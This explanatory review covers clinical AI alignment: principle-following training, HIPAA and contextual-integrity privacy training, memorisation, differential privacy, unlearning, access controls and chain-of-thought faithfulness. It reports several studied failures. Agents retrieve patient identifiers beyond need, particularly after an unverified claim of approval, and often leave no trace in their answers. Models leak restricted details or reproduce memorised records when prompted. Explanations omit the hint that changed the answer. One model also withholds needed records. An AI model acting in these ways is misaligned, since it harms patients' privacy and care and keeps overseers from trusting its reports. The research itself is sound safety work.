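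### Principles the model has not seen

A developer cannot train a new model for every hospital's code, so it matters whether a model that has learned to follow some principles will follow others. In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) began with a method that needs no training. The system prompt contains the principles, and the model writes an answer, rates it from 1 to 5 on each principle, and revises it if any rating is below 3. The model followed the principles better with this method than with the system prompt alone.

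In a second paper, *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026), Bell, Zhang and colleagues trained five models to do this routinely. Each training question came with 8 to 15 principles drawn at random from a pool of 125, so the models could not rely on a fixed set. The models first imitated examples of drafting, criticising and revising. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them when a judge preferred the revised answer to the draft, and penalised them if their drafts became worse than those of the untrained model.

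The test used principles that were absent from the models' training. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, preferred the trained models' answers to those of the same models with only a system prompt in 82.5 to 94.7 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. For medicine, which the training had not covered, the team used published professional standards and deliberately difficult questions, and the judge preferred the trained models' answers in 63.0 to 90.5 per cent of comparisons.

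The method also did better than ordinary constitutional training. The team trained a second version of one of the models with Constitutional AI and gave both versions the medical principles in the system prompt. In 72.4 per cent of comparisons, the judge preferred the version trained on varied principles. Practice in applying unfamiliar principles seems to help a model follow a new code more than the content of any particular set of principles does.

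These percentages don't measure how often a model breaks a rule. Bell and colleagues report a significant reduction in serious violations of the medical principles, compared with the system-prompt baseline, for two of the five models, Tulu and Mistral. This result is much weaker and would matter more to a hospital. The trained models' final answers were also more than twice as long as those from a plain system prompt. The team checked that length did not explain the judge's preferences, but only in comparisons with the untrained critique-and-revision method.

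Annotators hired through an online platform broadly agreed with the judge, preferring the trained model in 83.8 per cent of the 37 medical comparisons that had a clear majority. Bell and colleagues recommend that experts in the field check the answers and the reasoning before any real use. They also note that the method cannot rank principles. A medical code needs a way to rank them, because in the hard cases respecting a patient's refusal means allowing harm.

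### What general principles leave open

The main objection to constitutions is that broad principles leave most of the decision to whoever interprets them. He et al. measured this with 56 rules adapted from the published constitution for Anthropic's Claude models. Five open models judged whether answers in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. For two very broad rules, one on universal equality and one on humanity's benefit, there was disagreement in over 85 per cent of the conversations.

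The result for the 20 rules is less bad than it sounds, because five judges have many chances to disagree. The two physicians in the Japanese study disagreed on about a quarter of the criteria they judged, which were much more specific. If five physicians judged independently and each pair disagreed at that rate, at least one would dissent on roughly half of the criteria. Much of the ambiguity that He and colleagues found may therefore be ordinary disagreement between careful readers, although the 85 per cent figures are well above that estimate.

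One of the most disputed rules called for "caution and conservative judgment". Suppose the warfarin patient's clinic had put this rule in its model's system prompt. With her INR below target, a cautious prescriber who was worried about a stroke would raise the dose, while one worried about bleeding would first ask whether she had started any new drugs. The rule supports both responses, so a reviewer could not use it to show that the model had done anything wrong.

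He and colleagues propose two remedies, both borrowed from law. The first is to rewrite a rule until its readers agree. They gave one model twelve interpretive strategies, such as reading a rule narrowly by its words or broadly by its purpose, and measured the disagreement between the resulting verdicts on each conversation $s$:

$$D(s)=-\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y)$$

$P(y)$ is the share of the twelve readings that reach verdict $y$. The measure is 0 when all twelve agree and 1 when they split six to six. A second model then proposed new wordings, and the team kept those that lowered the average disagreement. In one rule, "must respect everyone's privacy" became "must not infringe upon anyone's privacy", and the disagreement fell from 0.345 to 0.096.

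Most of the seven people who compared the old and new versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but the change could be important for a clinical model. A duty to respect privacy might require the model to warn a nurse who pastes a patient's full record into a question that needs only an age, while a duty not to infringe privacy would let it answer without comment. The new rule may be easier to apply consistently because it requires less.

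The second remedy keeps the rule's wording and tells the judge models how to interpret it. Across the five most disputed rules, the five judges disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they had no such instructions. How much each strategy helped depended on the rule. Neither remedy guarantees that the judges' shared reading is correct, and He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgments may still differ from what the rule's writer intended.

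A more direct answer is to write principles for the clinical setting. MedConstBench offers some support, because the WHO text, written for health AI, usually did better than the AMA's general code for physicians. But the average difference was only 0.01 with Llama-3-8B included and about 0.06 without it. Rubrics are much more specific, but a criterion about clotting factor covers only one bleeding patient, and somebody has to write another for the next case. A hospital could reasonably put a short code in the system prompt and use physicians' criteria to test how the model applies it to common cases.

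Vague rules work in law partly because courts publish their reasons, follow earlier rulings and can overturn one another's decisions. He et al. point out that constitutional training has no equivalent. A judge model's interpretation of a rule goes directly into the reward, and doctors and patients have no procedure for appealing it.

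## Models trained on patient privacy law

Privacy law seems like better material for training a model than most codes of ethics, because it is more specific and published court decisions show how judges have applied it. But patient privacy involves two duties, and a developer can meet one and still fail at the other. The first, on disclosure, is that a model with a patient's record open should not put details from it into the wrong message. The second, on retention, is that a model trained on patients' records should not be able to reproduce them for someone with no right to see them.

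### One request judged by two standards

In the United States, the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) sets the main rules on disclosing patient information. It binds health insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle records for them. They may use and disclose identifiable health information without the patient's permission for treatment, payment, their own operations and certain public purposes. Most other disclosures, such as sending a record to an employer, need the patient's signed authorisation.

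Even when a disclosure has a permitted purpose, the minimum-necessary standard usually limits it to what that purpose requires. The standard does not apply when a provider requests or receives information for treatment, or when the information goes to the patient, according to a summary of the Rule quoted in *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (2026).

Suppose the warfarin patient is in hospital with her bleed, and a doctor there asks the urgent-care clinic for her record. A language model at the clinic prepares the reply. The record contains her INR results and her drug list, which includes an antidepressant. It also mentions a sexually transmitted infection from decades ago and a billing dispute. HIPAA allows the clinic to send all of it because the request is for treatment.

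Contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, leads to a different answer. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting, given the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the condition of transfer. Here the clinic sends a hospital doctor information about the patient, in confidence, to help treat a bleed. The INR results and drug list fit that purpose, but the old infection and the billing dispute don't, even though the law allows the clinic to send them. If her insurer had asked for the record so it could pay the hospital, HIPAA's minimum-necessary limit would apply, and the law and the theory would lead to largely the same result.

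Sharing less of a patient's record carries a clinical risk. A model might withhold an antidepressant prescription as a private psychiatric detail, but several common antidepressants make bleeding more likely in patients who take warfarin. *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which a cardiologist is checking whether a patient's amiodarone and warfarin interact. A system that shares as little as possible may leave out the irregular heartbeat that the amiodarone treats, even though that condition affects the decision about blood thinners.

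### Training on legal cases

*GoldCoin* (Fan, Li et al., 2024) was an early attempt to teach HIPAA to language models. The researchers split the Privacy Rule into clauses and found 269 that permit a disclosure and 40 that forbid one. They had GPT-4 write fictional cases for each clause and kept one of them. They then fine-tuned four open models to read a case, identify the sender, recipient and other elements of contextual integrity, cite the relevant clause, and decide whether it permits or forbids the disclosure. They tested the models on 107 real American court cases.

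Training on the text of the law alone gave mixed results, and the accuracy of one model, Llama2-7B, fell from 56 to 43 per cent. Training on the fictional cases raised it to 79 per cent, the highest of the four. The cited clauses were less reliable than the verdicts. Mistral-7B reached the right verdict in 81 cases but cited the right clause in only 55, so in at least 26 cases it gave the right verdict with the wrong legal basis, which would be little use to a hospital that had to defend the decision.

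Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Context Reasoner*, added reinforcement learning. They used 6,348 cases on two European laws and HIPAA, of which only 211 concerned HIPAA. HIPAA permitted the disclosure in 86 of those, prohibited it in 19, and did not apply in 106. The team first fine-tuned a model with seven billion weights on automatically checked reasoning from a much larger model, then gave it a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

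The original Qwen model answered 76.7 per cent of the HIPAA test cases correctly, compared with 86.0 per cent after legal fine-tuning and 88.4 per cent after reinforcement learning. These percentages match 33, 37 and 38 correct answers out of 43, which is about the fifth of the 211 cases that the team set aside for testing. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have added one correct answer. If the test set had the same mix of cases as the whole collection, it contained only about four prohibited disclosures.

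That mix also makes GoldCoin's results look weaker. If its court cases had a similar balance of permitted and prohibited disclosures, a program that always answered "permit" would have been correct about 82 per cent of the time, more often than any of the trained models. The trained models' macro-F1, a measure on which that strategy scores poorly, was between 0.59 and 0.67, so they had learned something about the law but not enough to decide what patient data a clinic may send.

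Hu and colleagues found no general loss of ability. Their model scored 70.5 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, up from 68.4 per cent for the reasoning model they started with. They did not measure whether the model became less helpful with ordinary clinical tasks, and neither project tested whether a model that labels a disclosure "prohibited" would refrain from making it.

### Training on what a message contains

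In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) cite earlier evidence that models' answers to questions about privacy differ sharply from their behaviour when they carry out a task, so the team trained on tasks. GPT-4 wrote fictional assignments, such as sending an email or chat message, in ten areas of life including healthcare. Each assignment mixed details the message needed with details it should leave out, without marking which was which. The team used 590 assignments for training and the rest for validation and testing.

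The model reasoned about each detail and then wrote the message. A program searched the message for keywords and calculated the reward:

$$R=\frac{|A_{\text{present}}|}{|A|}-\frac{|D_{\text{present}}|}{|D|}$$

Here $A$ is the set of required keywords, $D$ is the set of restricted ones, and "present" marks those that appear in the message. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

Suppose a clinic's model writes to a physiotherapist. The required details are the patient's name, her knee injury, the date of her operation and her blood thinner, and the restricted ones are her HIV status and an unpaid bill. A message with all four required details and her HIV status scores 1 − ½ = 0.5, the same as a message with two required details and nothing restricted. Revealing her HIV status therefore lowers the score only as much as leaving out two required details. The formula also doesn't detect paraphrases,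 so a message that mentioned her antiretroviral tablets could earn the full reward.

Despite this crude reward, the models improved on PrivacyLens, a separate human-annotated benchmark with longer, more realistic tasks. A judge model rated the helpfulness of answers from 0 to 3, and the leakage figures count only answers rated 2 or 3, so a model could not score well by refusing.

| Model | Helpful answers that leaked | Average helpfulness |
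|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 52.1% | 1.78 |
| Mistral-7B, prompted to reason about privacy | 46.6% | 1.17 |
| Mistral-7B, after reinforcement learning | 29.6% | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 52.4% | 1.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted to reason about privacy | 45.7% | 2.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after reinforcement learning | 33.9% | 2.08 |

Training reduced leaks without the loss of helpfulness that the prompt caused in Mistral-7B, but about a third of helpful answers still revealed restricted details. Penalising leaks more heavily made little difference. When Lan and colleagues gave restricted details four times the weight of required ones, Qwen2.5-7B leaked in 35.3 per cent of its helpful answers.

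One 2026 successor, *It Takes Two*, trains a model on its own improved outputs and reports a better combination of complete answers and minimal disclosure than reinforcement learning achieved. *PrivMeSA* (2026) is closer to hospital practice. A local model works on the patient's case and consults a larger model on an outside server, so privacy depends on what the local model includes in its requests. When the reward covered only accuracy, the local model sent a personal detail in 40.1 per cent of training episodes. With privacy terms added to the reward, the figure was 6.6 per cent, and accuracy was practically the same (0.502, compared with 0.499). The result is encouraging, but the attacker program used in training also counted the leaks, and a different attacker might find more.

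Larger models still leak private information. In *Capable but Careless* (2026), 12 of 15 AI agents did so in more than half of the test tasks, which were invented, deliberately difficult and drew on a user's personal apps. Changes that needed no retraining cut leaks by 33 to 36 percentage points and made the agents more useful. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), GPT-6 Astra retrieved a job candidate's background check and passed it to a hiring manager who did not need it. Neither test was clinical, so they provide little evidence of how often a hospital's model would do the same.

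### What a model retains from its training records

Training on real patient records can make a model better at diagnosis. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven health system. Its first diagnosis was then correct in 54.8 per cent of cases, up from 48.6 per cent. But when prompted with parts of its training records, the model reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information across 10,000 responses. Most were dates or ages, but 901 were names of patients or doctors.

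Removing identifying details before training is a common precaution. Li and colleagues deliberately left them in, but their results show the limits of removing them. A manual review of 200 responses that overlapped noticeably with the original records found 30 identifying details that the automatic detector had missed, and 98 sensitive details outside the standard definition, such as histories of substance use and the death of a relative.

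An attacker would rarely have part of a patient's record already. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) tested what someone could learn with less information. They trained a nine-billion-weight model on 378,035 identifiable notes about 26,948 patients from small American family practices, then prompted it to write a note about a particular patient given only public facts such as age, occupation and marital status. On average, 4.8 per cent of the note matched long passages in that patient's real notes, and the model did barely better than chance at revealing sensitive diagnoses.

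The result was very different when the prompt contained the patient's name, date of birth, last appointment date, doctor and clinic, most of which a relative could find in an appointment reminder. In 95.9 per cent of attempts, the model copied at least one passage of 30 or more consecutive tokens (words or word fragments) from the patient's notes. The study measured how well diagnoses could be recovered using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a condition receives a higher score than one without it, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Counting only generated notes that mentioned the condition, the AUROC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV.

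The model might have predicted these diagnoses from age, sex or the type of clinic. To check this, Ronaghi and colleagues gave it the same kinds of prompts about similar patients who were not in its training data. For abortion and HIV, AUROC was about 0.3 lower, so most of its success came from having trained on the patients' notes.

The amount of copied text overstates the harm, since 36 per cent of it was standard wording such as lists of normal findings. The model tested had also not yet been trained to act as an assistant, and every patient in the training data had at least one sensitive diagnosis. These rates therefore don't describe a typical hospital product, but they show that restricting who can open the records is not enough if many more people can use a model trained on them.

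### Differential privacy and its cost

Developers can limit in advance how much any record affects a model. Differential privacy is the standard mathematical form of that limit. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record, and any set $S$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

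The formula compares the results of training with and without the record. A smaller $\varepsilon$ requires the two sets of results to be closer, and $\delta$ is a very small allowance for exceptions. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a woman's note was in the training data. Ignoring $\delta$, if $\varepsilon$ is 1, nothing that person learns from the model can justify an estimate above 73 per cent. If $\varepsilon$ is 7, the limit is 99.9 per cent, so the guarantee offers almost no protection against a determined attacker.

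A differential privacy guarantee depends as much on what counts as a "record" as on $\varepsilon$. The patients in Ronaghi and colleagues' data had 14 notes each on average. If a developer protected each note with an $\varepsilon$ of 1, the guarantee for a patient with 14 notes would weaken to an $\varepsilon$ of 14. A hospital should therefore ask for the $\varepsilon$ per patient.

Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual method, in which the training program caps the size of the adjustments that come from the data and adds random noise to them. This makes training less efficient and the final model less accurate. The measured effects vary a great deal. *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025) cites accuracy losses of 40 per cent or more on clinical text, and finds that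 a small model loses less accuracy when it learns from a larger, privately trained one.

*PrivMedChat* (2026) reports a modest loss of performance for a medical chatbot trained at $\varepsilon$ values of 1, 3, 5 and 7. One measure of word overlap with reference answers stayed between 0.149 and 0.154 at all four levels. But word overlap is a poor measure of whether advice is safe, and the private models were also biased towards the most common category of answer. This bias is worrying in medicine because a rare disease appears in few records, and the added noise can easily hide what the model would have learned from them.

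Private reinforcement learning has done better, but on arithmetic and mathematics problems. In *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026), it retained 85 to 90 per cent of the improvement from ordinary training. Clinical records are a harder test because they are longer and patients often have several. Even perfect privacy in training would not stop a model from disclosing an HIV diagnosis by copying it from a record it was given.

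### Removing a patient from a trained model

Some patients will want their records removed after a model has been trained on them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have personal data erased, with exceptions that include some public-health and research uses. HIPAA lets patients ask for corrections to their records but gives them no general right to erasure.

A trained model does not store a patient's note as a separate entry that can simply be deleted, as a database does. During training, the note changed an enormous number of weights by tiny amounts. Thousands of other notes changed the same weights, and each later adjustment built on the earlier ones. Further training does not reliably erase the traces. Li and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning for another task, a medical model retained up to 87 per cent of the passages it had memorised.

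The dependable solution is to retrain the model without the patient's notes. Ronaghi and colleagues' model would need three passes through about a billion tokens for each batch of deletion requests. Researchers are developing methods that need less computation, known as machine unlearning, which try to reverse the effect of selected records. *REMEDI* (2026) proposes that the altered model should behave exactly like one retrained without the deleted records.

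That comparison is fairer than checking whether the model can still guess the patient's diagnosis. A model that has never seen a heavy smoker's record may still connect his chronic cough with lung disease because it learned the connection from other people's records. *AMNESIA* (2026) therefore tests both recall and inference, with eight questions about each of 8,820 patient notes. Good results on such tests are useful evidence, but a different prompt might still recover text that the test questions did not.

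In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Regulators must consider, among other things, how likely it is that someone could extract the data. By that standard, a model like the one Ronaghi and colleagues tested could still contain personal data, and its developer might have to retrain or withdraw it to honour an erasure request. A hospital can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping records out of training and letting the model read them only when a task requires them. It can then honour an erasure request by deleting the file and any copies in logs and backups.

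### Controls outside the model

Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, used 100 invented patient records to test whether five models opened the records they needed and no others. Some tasks needed only clinical information, while others needed identifying details, which the models could retrieve with a separate tool. The researchers planted unique markers in those details, logged every use of the tool, and searched the final answers for the markers.

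Under the strictest written policy, three models retrieved identifying details that the clinical question didn't need in 1.3 to 6.7 per cent of trials. In roughly half to nine-tenths of those cases, no marker appeared in the answer, so a reviewer who read only the answer would have missed the access. When a user claimed, without evidence, that the access had been approved, the models retrieved the details in 43 to 76 per cent of trials across the three stricter policy levels, compared with 0.3 to 1.3 per cent for a plain request.

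Claude Opus 4.8 never retrieved the details unnecessarily, but under one policy it failed to retrieve them in 15.4 per cent of the cases that required them. Lee and colleagues' standard is stricter than the law, because HIPAA exempts treatment from the minimum-necessary rule and organisations usually apply that rule by staff role instead of checking each request. A hospital could still reasonably apply the stricter standard to software that can open thousands of records in an hour.

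*Privacy Conductor* (2026) points out that after privacy training "the model still makes the decision", and argues for limiting what reaches the model. Lee and colleagues' results support this. They added a check before each use of the tool by one of the models, which reduced its hidden access from 3.7 per cent to almost zero. An ordinary program that allowed the tool only for certain types of task worked as well as a check by another language model. Both checks used the researchers' own definition of a necessary request, so a hospital with less clear-cut tasks should expect more mistakes.

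Lee and colleagues also recommend logging each retrieval with its task and purpose. If the warfarin patient's old infection appeared in a message to her employer, the log could show whether the model had opened the wrong part of her record or a staff member had pasted that detail in. The log would not settle who is accountable, but HIPAA places that duty on organisations. The clinic must have a named privacy official, and after a breach it must notify the patient within 60 days of discovering it. A federal office can fine the clinic, or a software company that handles records for it. HIPAA gives the patient no right to sue, so she would have to seek compensation under state law.

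## Whether a clinical model's stated reasons are its real reasons

A model can give the right answer but state the wrong reason, as one of the models trained on HIPAA did when it reached correct verdicts but cited the wrong clauses. The physicians who preferred MedGuideX's explanations judged the text, not whether the reasoning it described had produced the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what led to the answer, and plausible if it convinces the reader. A licensing board that asks why the warfarin patient's dose went up needs a faithful explanation, because one that is only plausible could lead the clinic to fix the wrong thing.

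### Four things offered as an explanation

Suppose the clinic's software shows the proposed dose increase with a link to a dosing guideline, a log entry, a chart of the inputs that mattered most, and a paragraph of reasoning.

The link lets the nurse practitioner check that the guideline exists and recommends a higher dose at an INR of 1.6. It doesn't show that the model used the guideline, or that the guideline suits this patient. *Beyond Explainability* (Hackstadt, 2026) describes a failure of this kind in IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments. For a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, Watson proposed a drug used only when the cancer has spread there, and cited a study showing that the drug worked.

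If a patient's antibiotic was missing from a language model's input, a log of that input would prove the omission, but it couldn't show why the input led the model to recommend a particular dose. A log from the expert system MYCIN could show why it made a recommendation, because its computation consisted of readable rules. A complete log of a language model's computation would list billions of multiplications instead of such rules.

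The chart estimates how much each input affected the output. For a scan it is usually a heatmap over the image, and for a patient record it might be a ranked list with the INR first and age second. These methods show which inputs mattered but not how the model used them. They are also approximations, and Hackstadt points out that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model itself. He cites a 2025 meta-analysis that found these methods had low fidelity to the model in medical imaging, and other work in which imperceptible changes to an image altered the heatmap. In the warfarin case, even a perfect chart would not have shown the problem, because a drug missing from the record can't appear in a ranking of inputs.

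Of the explanations a model can give, a paragraph of reasoning looks most like what a doctor would say. Reasoning written before the answer can influence it, unlike an explanation written afterwards, because each word a language model writes depends on the words before it. But the model may already favour one dose so strongly that almost any reasoning would lead to that dose.

### Changing one thing and asking again

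Because researchers can't determine a model's reasons from its weights, they test how its answers respond to changes. They ask a question, record the answer and explanation, then ask again with one change, such as an added line suggesting a wrong answer. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the added line probably caused the switch. If the new explanation mentions only the patient's symptoms, it has probably left out the cause. Researchers can also change a fact about the patient, or edit the model's reasoning and have it continue from there. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and reworded it.

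By 2025, tests of this kind on general questions had repeatedly shown that models' explanations often leave out what changed the answer. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Yanda Chen and co-authors, 2025) is one example. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to medicine, testing three commercial models from 2025 on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam.

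| Model | Correct without a hint | Chose the wrong answer named in a hint | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | Almost never |

The hint was blunt ("The correct answer is option B"), and developers train models to take users' statements seriously, so the high rate of agreement is not very surprising. Failing to mention the hint is a worse problem. Suppose a family doctor's referral letter says "probably a panic attack", and a hospital's model agrees, citing the patient's youth and normal heart tracing. The emergency doctor may take this as a second opinion when it only repeats the first. Mentioning the hint didn't stop Claude from following it, but a reader would at least have known to discount the answer.

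Not every irrelevant cue has this effect. When Afolabi and colleagues showed the models three examples in which the right answer was always option B, the models wrongly chose B on later questions only 1 or 2 per cent of the time.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. The study sampled many explanations for each question. When the hint was a professor's suggestion, the share of questions for which one small model gave at least one faithful explanation in 16 attempts rose to nearly 90 per cent. The other two models stayed below 50 per cent, and extra attempts made little difference for less obvious hints. The distinction is fair, since every explanation leaves something out, but it is little help to a reviewer who has only one explanation from the day of the decision if that explanation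 omitted what changed the answer.

Other tests remove the facts that a model cites as reasons for its answer. Afolabi and colleagues had each model support its steps with phrases from the question, then blanked out the phrases one at a time. Only about 10 per cent of the removals changed the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar test with six models and 150 questions, in which the answer changed for 23.3 per cent of the cited concepts.

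Both figures probably make the explanations look worse than they are. One of Bolla and colleagues' questions describes a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, which together suggest DiGeorge syndrome. GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer when the jaw and palate findings were removed, so the team counted them as unused. But the heart defect still suggested the same diagnosis, and a doctor might also have kept that answer. When several findings support one conclusion, removing one may not change the answer even if the model used them all.

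Bolla and colleagues also found that removals changed the answer more often when the model had been wrong (39.8 per cent) than when it had been right (21.2 per cent), and they suspect that the right answers often came from shortcuts. A simpler explanation is that a model with low confidence in an answer will change it after almost any edit. Afolabi and colleagues likewise report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones. But ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers to correct, and its accuracy over all 100 questions fell by two points.

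*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by checking the reasoning as well as the answer. In one question, Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose acetazolamide as the drug that prevents acute mountain sickness. When the team changed "acute" to "chronic", which is a different illness, the model chose acetazolamide again. The drug may be a defensible choice for both, but the model's reasoning still discussed the acute illness, which the question no longer mentioned.

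The team made many such edits, reversing a symptom, a severity or the patient's age or sex, and tested eleven open models:

| | Answer changed | Answer stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the edit | 2.9% | 7.6% |
| Reasoning did not mention the edit | 16.6% | 72.9% |

(Two of these figures, 7.6 and 16.6, follow from the others by subtraction.)

The 72.9 per cent figure overstates the problem. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5 per cent of them, so keeping it was usually reasonable. A model might also have taken the new fact into account without repeating it. The 16.6 per cent is more concerning, because in those cases the edit changed the answer but the reasoning never mentioned it. The clinicians also reviewed 75 changed answers and agreed that ten were harmful. In one, changing a demographic detail led the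 model to classify a patient with apparent sepsis as non-urgent.

Two further results support the view that the reasoning contributed little. Deleting or corrupting parts of it left accuracy almost unchanged in most of the 14 models tested this way, and nine open models did about as well, at the median, when they answered with no reasoning at all. Xu, Gao and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", but note that it may still help a reader check an answer. Models can also often recognise the answer to a multiple-choice exam question outright. Most of the models were small and all were old by late 2026, so reasoning may matter more when a newer model works through a long hospital record.

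All of these tests examine only the model's inputs and outputs. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found no clinical study that compared a model's internal computation with the reasoning it wrote. *Lie to Me* describes a method that makes this comparison unnecessary. The model translates a question into a short program, and the computer runs the program to get the answer, so the written steps produce the answer. A hospital could run the rheumatic fever function on a patient's record in much the same way. The method still doesn't explain how the model translates the question, though, and if the model enters "no heart disease" for a girl who has it, the program will run correctly but give the wrong age.

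### Correct diagnoses with unsafe decisions on the way

Even a faithful explanation of a final diagnosis covers only the last decision of a hospital stay. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined the earlier decisions in 300 cases: 96 heart patients from a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from MIMIC-IV, an American research database, and 108 teaching cases from the ASCENT benchmark. The researchers replayed each case in stages, usually a day at a time. At every stage, a system received only the results available by then and its own earlier decisions. It had to propose diagnoses, tests and treatments, and recommend whether to keep the patient in hospital.

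Suppose a man has chest pain at rest, but his first ECG and blood tests are normal. On the second day the pain returns, and the model proposes sending him home without repeating the tests. On the third day an X-ray study of his heart's arteries shows narrowing, and the model correctly diagnoses coronary disease. A test that scored only the final diagnosis would count this as a success. Under the study's criteria, the plan to discharge him could count as a risk of moderate or severe harm. The replay also overstates the model's performance, since the model saw the decisive result only because his real doctors kept him in hospital and ordered the X-ray study.

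The team tested seven systems on the Chinese cases, including GPT-5.6 Sol, several open models and two groups of cooperating models. A judge model rated each decision's potential harm from 0 (none) to 3 (severe) and, separately, whether the decision was clinically acceptable. People with clinical backgrounds then rated 300 complete cases, with three raters per case, and senior physicians settled the large disagreements. The published rates are estimates for all 1,289 completed runs, based on these human ratings.

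| Cases | Correct final diagnoses that followed a decision with moderate or severe potential harm (95% interval) | Correct final diagnoses that followed an unacceptable decision |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% (42.9–66.9) | 24.8% |
| MIMIC-IV | 76.2% (59.5–87.5) | 51.0% |
| ASCENT | 39.6% (25.8–55.3) | 24.3% |

The first two rows are not directly comparable, because data rules prevented GPT-5.6 Sol and another strong model from being run on the American records. The three single models that ran on every source had a harm figure of 63.6 per cent in the Chinese hospital. GPT-5.6 Sol did best there, with an acceptable final diagnosis in 91.6 per cent of cases, but 35.2 per cent of those diagnoses came after a potentially harmful decision.

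The most common failure in the Chinese cases was leaving out something urgent, which made up 42 per cent of the failures physicians identified. Settling on a diagnosis too early came next, at 15 per cent. Omissions are a particular problem for anyone who relies on a model's stated reasons, because an explanation of the proposed treatment doesn't show which treatments the model never considered.

Chen and colleagues measured potential harm, so the figures don't mean that over half of these patients would have been injured. The study also didn't rate the decisions of the patients' doctors in the same way, and some of those may have been risky too. In a pilot where ten raters judged the same 50 decisions, their agreement on moderate or severe harm was only 0.16, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A hospital that relied on the judge model alone would have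 reported 50.0 per cent of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5 per cent by the human standard.

In a second experiment, the systems saw the whole record at once and had to decide as if it were still an earlier day. In about half of those decisions, they cited results that did not yet exist on that day. The team could detect many of these cases because each result had a random code and the systems had to list the codes they relied on, which could then be checked against the dates. The judge model rated the working diagnosis as matching the final one 90.9 per cent of the time, but rated only 41.9 per cent of the decisions as defensible on what doctors could have known that day. The citations revealed evidence that a system could not properly have used, although they didn't prove why it made a decision.

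To test the effect of intervening, the team also stopped 150 cases at the first apparent error and continued each one in several ways. With no feedback, the error had gone by the next stage in 24.0 per cent of cases. The figure was 24.8 per cent when the system was told that its decision was rejected and that it should reconsider, and 73.6 per cent when a correction named the problem, the right action and the reason.

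But new and unrelated unsafe decisions followed 30.2 per cent of these corrections within two stages, compared with 19.7 per cent after a bare rejection. Chen and colleagues suspect that systems kept applying the correction after new results had made it outdated. Physicians confirmed the original error in only 84 of the 150 cases, so many of the corrections fixed something that a doctor might have left alone. The pattern was similar in the confirmed cases. For the warfarin clinic, this suggests that a "reject" button offers little protection if the model goes on managing the patient. The nurse practitioner would have to say what was wrong and check the next few recommendations.

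### Validation against explanation

Some writers conclude that medicine should stop requiring explanations from models and test them properly instead. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it worked. Hackstadt, an undergraduate health care ethics intern at Santa Clara University, wants regulators to require rigorous validation first and models with a readable structure second. He would allow after-the-fact explanation only for auditing a whole model, never for explaining an individual prediction to a patient. He argues that an explanation has no bearing on whether a prediction is right and can make people trust a wrong one. The ratings in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* offer a little support for his concern about trust. Five physicians found clear differences in quality between the three models' answers to patients'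 questions, while ten laypeople rated them all about equally well.

The reply is that patients and courts deal with single decisions, and validation gives only a rate. If a model proposes the right dose 95 times in 100, the woman with the bleed still doesn't know whether hers was one of the other five. Hackstadt accepts part of this. He thinks a clinician who can't say how a model reached its recommendation can't obtain fully informed consent, so he prefers decision trees and other readable models, and he cites research suggesting that they lose little accuracy in clinical settings. Readable models work for a risk score based on twenty measurements, but none can yet interpret a free-text record the way a language model does. American device law also gives weight to whether a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation, so developers have a legal motive to supply reasons whether or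 not those are the model's real reasons.

The case for validation is strong, but it depends on what people validate. A hospital that checked only final diagnoses would have passed GPT-5.6 Sol with a score of 91.6 per cent and missed the unsafe decisions in a third of its successful cases.

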